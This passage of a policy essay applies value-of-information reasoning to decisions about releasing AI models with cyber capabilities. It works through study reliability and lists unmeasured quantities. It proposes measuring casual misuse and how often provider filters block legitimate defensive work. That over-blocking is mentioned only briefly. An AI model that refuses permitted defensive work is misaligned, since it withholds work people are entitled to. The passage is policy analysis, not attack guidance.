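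Suppose a study of whether a is 80 or 200 gives the right answer 80% of the time. If it indicates 80, full restriction has an expected cost of 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52, which is still more than the 50 for full defence. The planner therefore chooses full defence whatever the study finds, and the study is worth nothing. A study is useful only if its reliability is above about 83%. At 90%, restriction has an expected cost of 46 when the study indicates 80, and the average over both possible findings falls from 50 to 48, so the study is worth 2. The planner may therefore do better to fund one reliable study than several weak ones.

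In standard theory, information can't have a negative value, since a planner can always ignore it. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the practical question is whether more information is worth its cost. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) discusses an exception in which people who plan for the worst case can be worse off after learning something they can't ignore. A regulator required to act on every alarming finding may be in a similar position.

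Commey lists six quantities that a real release decision needs and that nobody has measured:

- how long skilled attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long defenders take to get one they can legally use, and at what cost;
- how long it takes to get from access to working protection;
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
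- how much protection broader participation adds, and how the cost of turning a model to defence compares with the cost of turning it to attack;
- how often providers' filters block legitimate defensive work, and how long an override takes.

Researchers have worked hard to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, which bears on how quickly attackers can find substitutes. Yet in the simulation, moving that speed from the lowest quarter of its range to the highest changes the share for controlled access by about 12 percentage points, while the same move for harm from casual misuse changes it by almost 36. These changes don't measure regret, and they depend on the ranges Commey chose. Still, harm from casual misuse is probably the quantity most worth measuring in cybersecurity, because it matters to all three positions and there is little good evidence about it.

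Measuring the last item on the list may be worth less, but it would cost so little that someone should do it anyway. Developers already hold much of the data, and an experiment could supply the rest by timing investigators with and without filters. Paying 60 investigators $60 an hour for 40 hours each would cost $144,000. If one unit in the planner's example is $1 million, a study with 90% reliability is worth $2 million, about 14 times the cost of that experiment.

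Casual misuse is harder to study because laboratory tests can't show how many people will attempt it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks the risk of cyberattack into the number of attackers, the number of attempts and what happens at each step of an attack. Tests of AI models mostly help estimate the last of these, and even those estimates can be wrong. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in its developer's own checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

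Firms that help victims recover from attacks could record how skilled each attacker seemed and whether the attacker had used an AI model. Researchers could then compare the months before and after the release of a strong open-weight model such as GLM-5.3. If unskilled attackers carried out more of the kinds of attack that the new model made easier, while other kinds stayed level, that would be better evidence of the model's effect than an overall rise in attacks, which could have other causes. The firms would need to start keeping these records before the next release for researchers to make this comparison.
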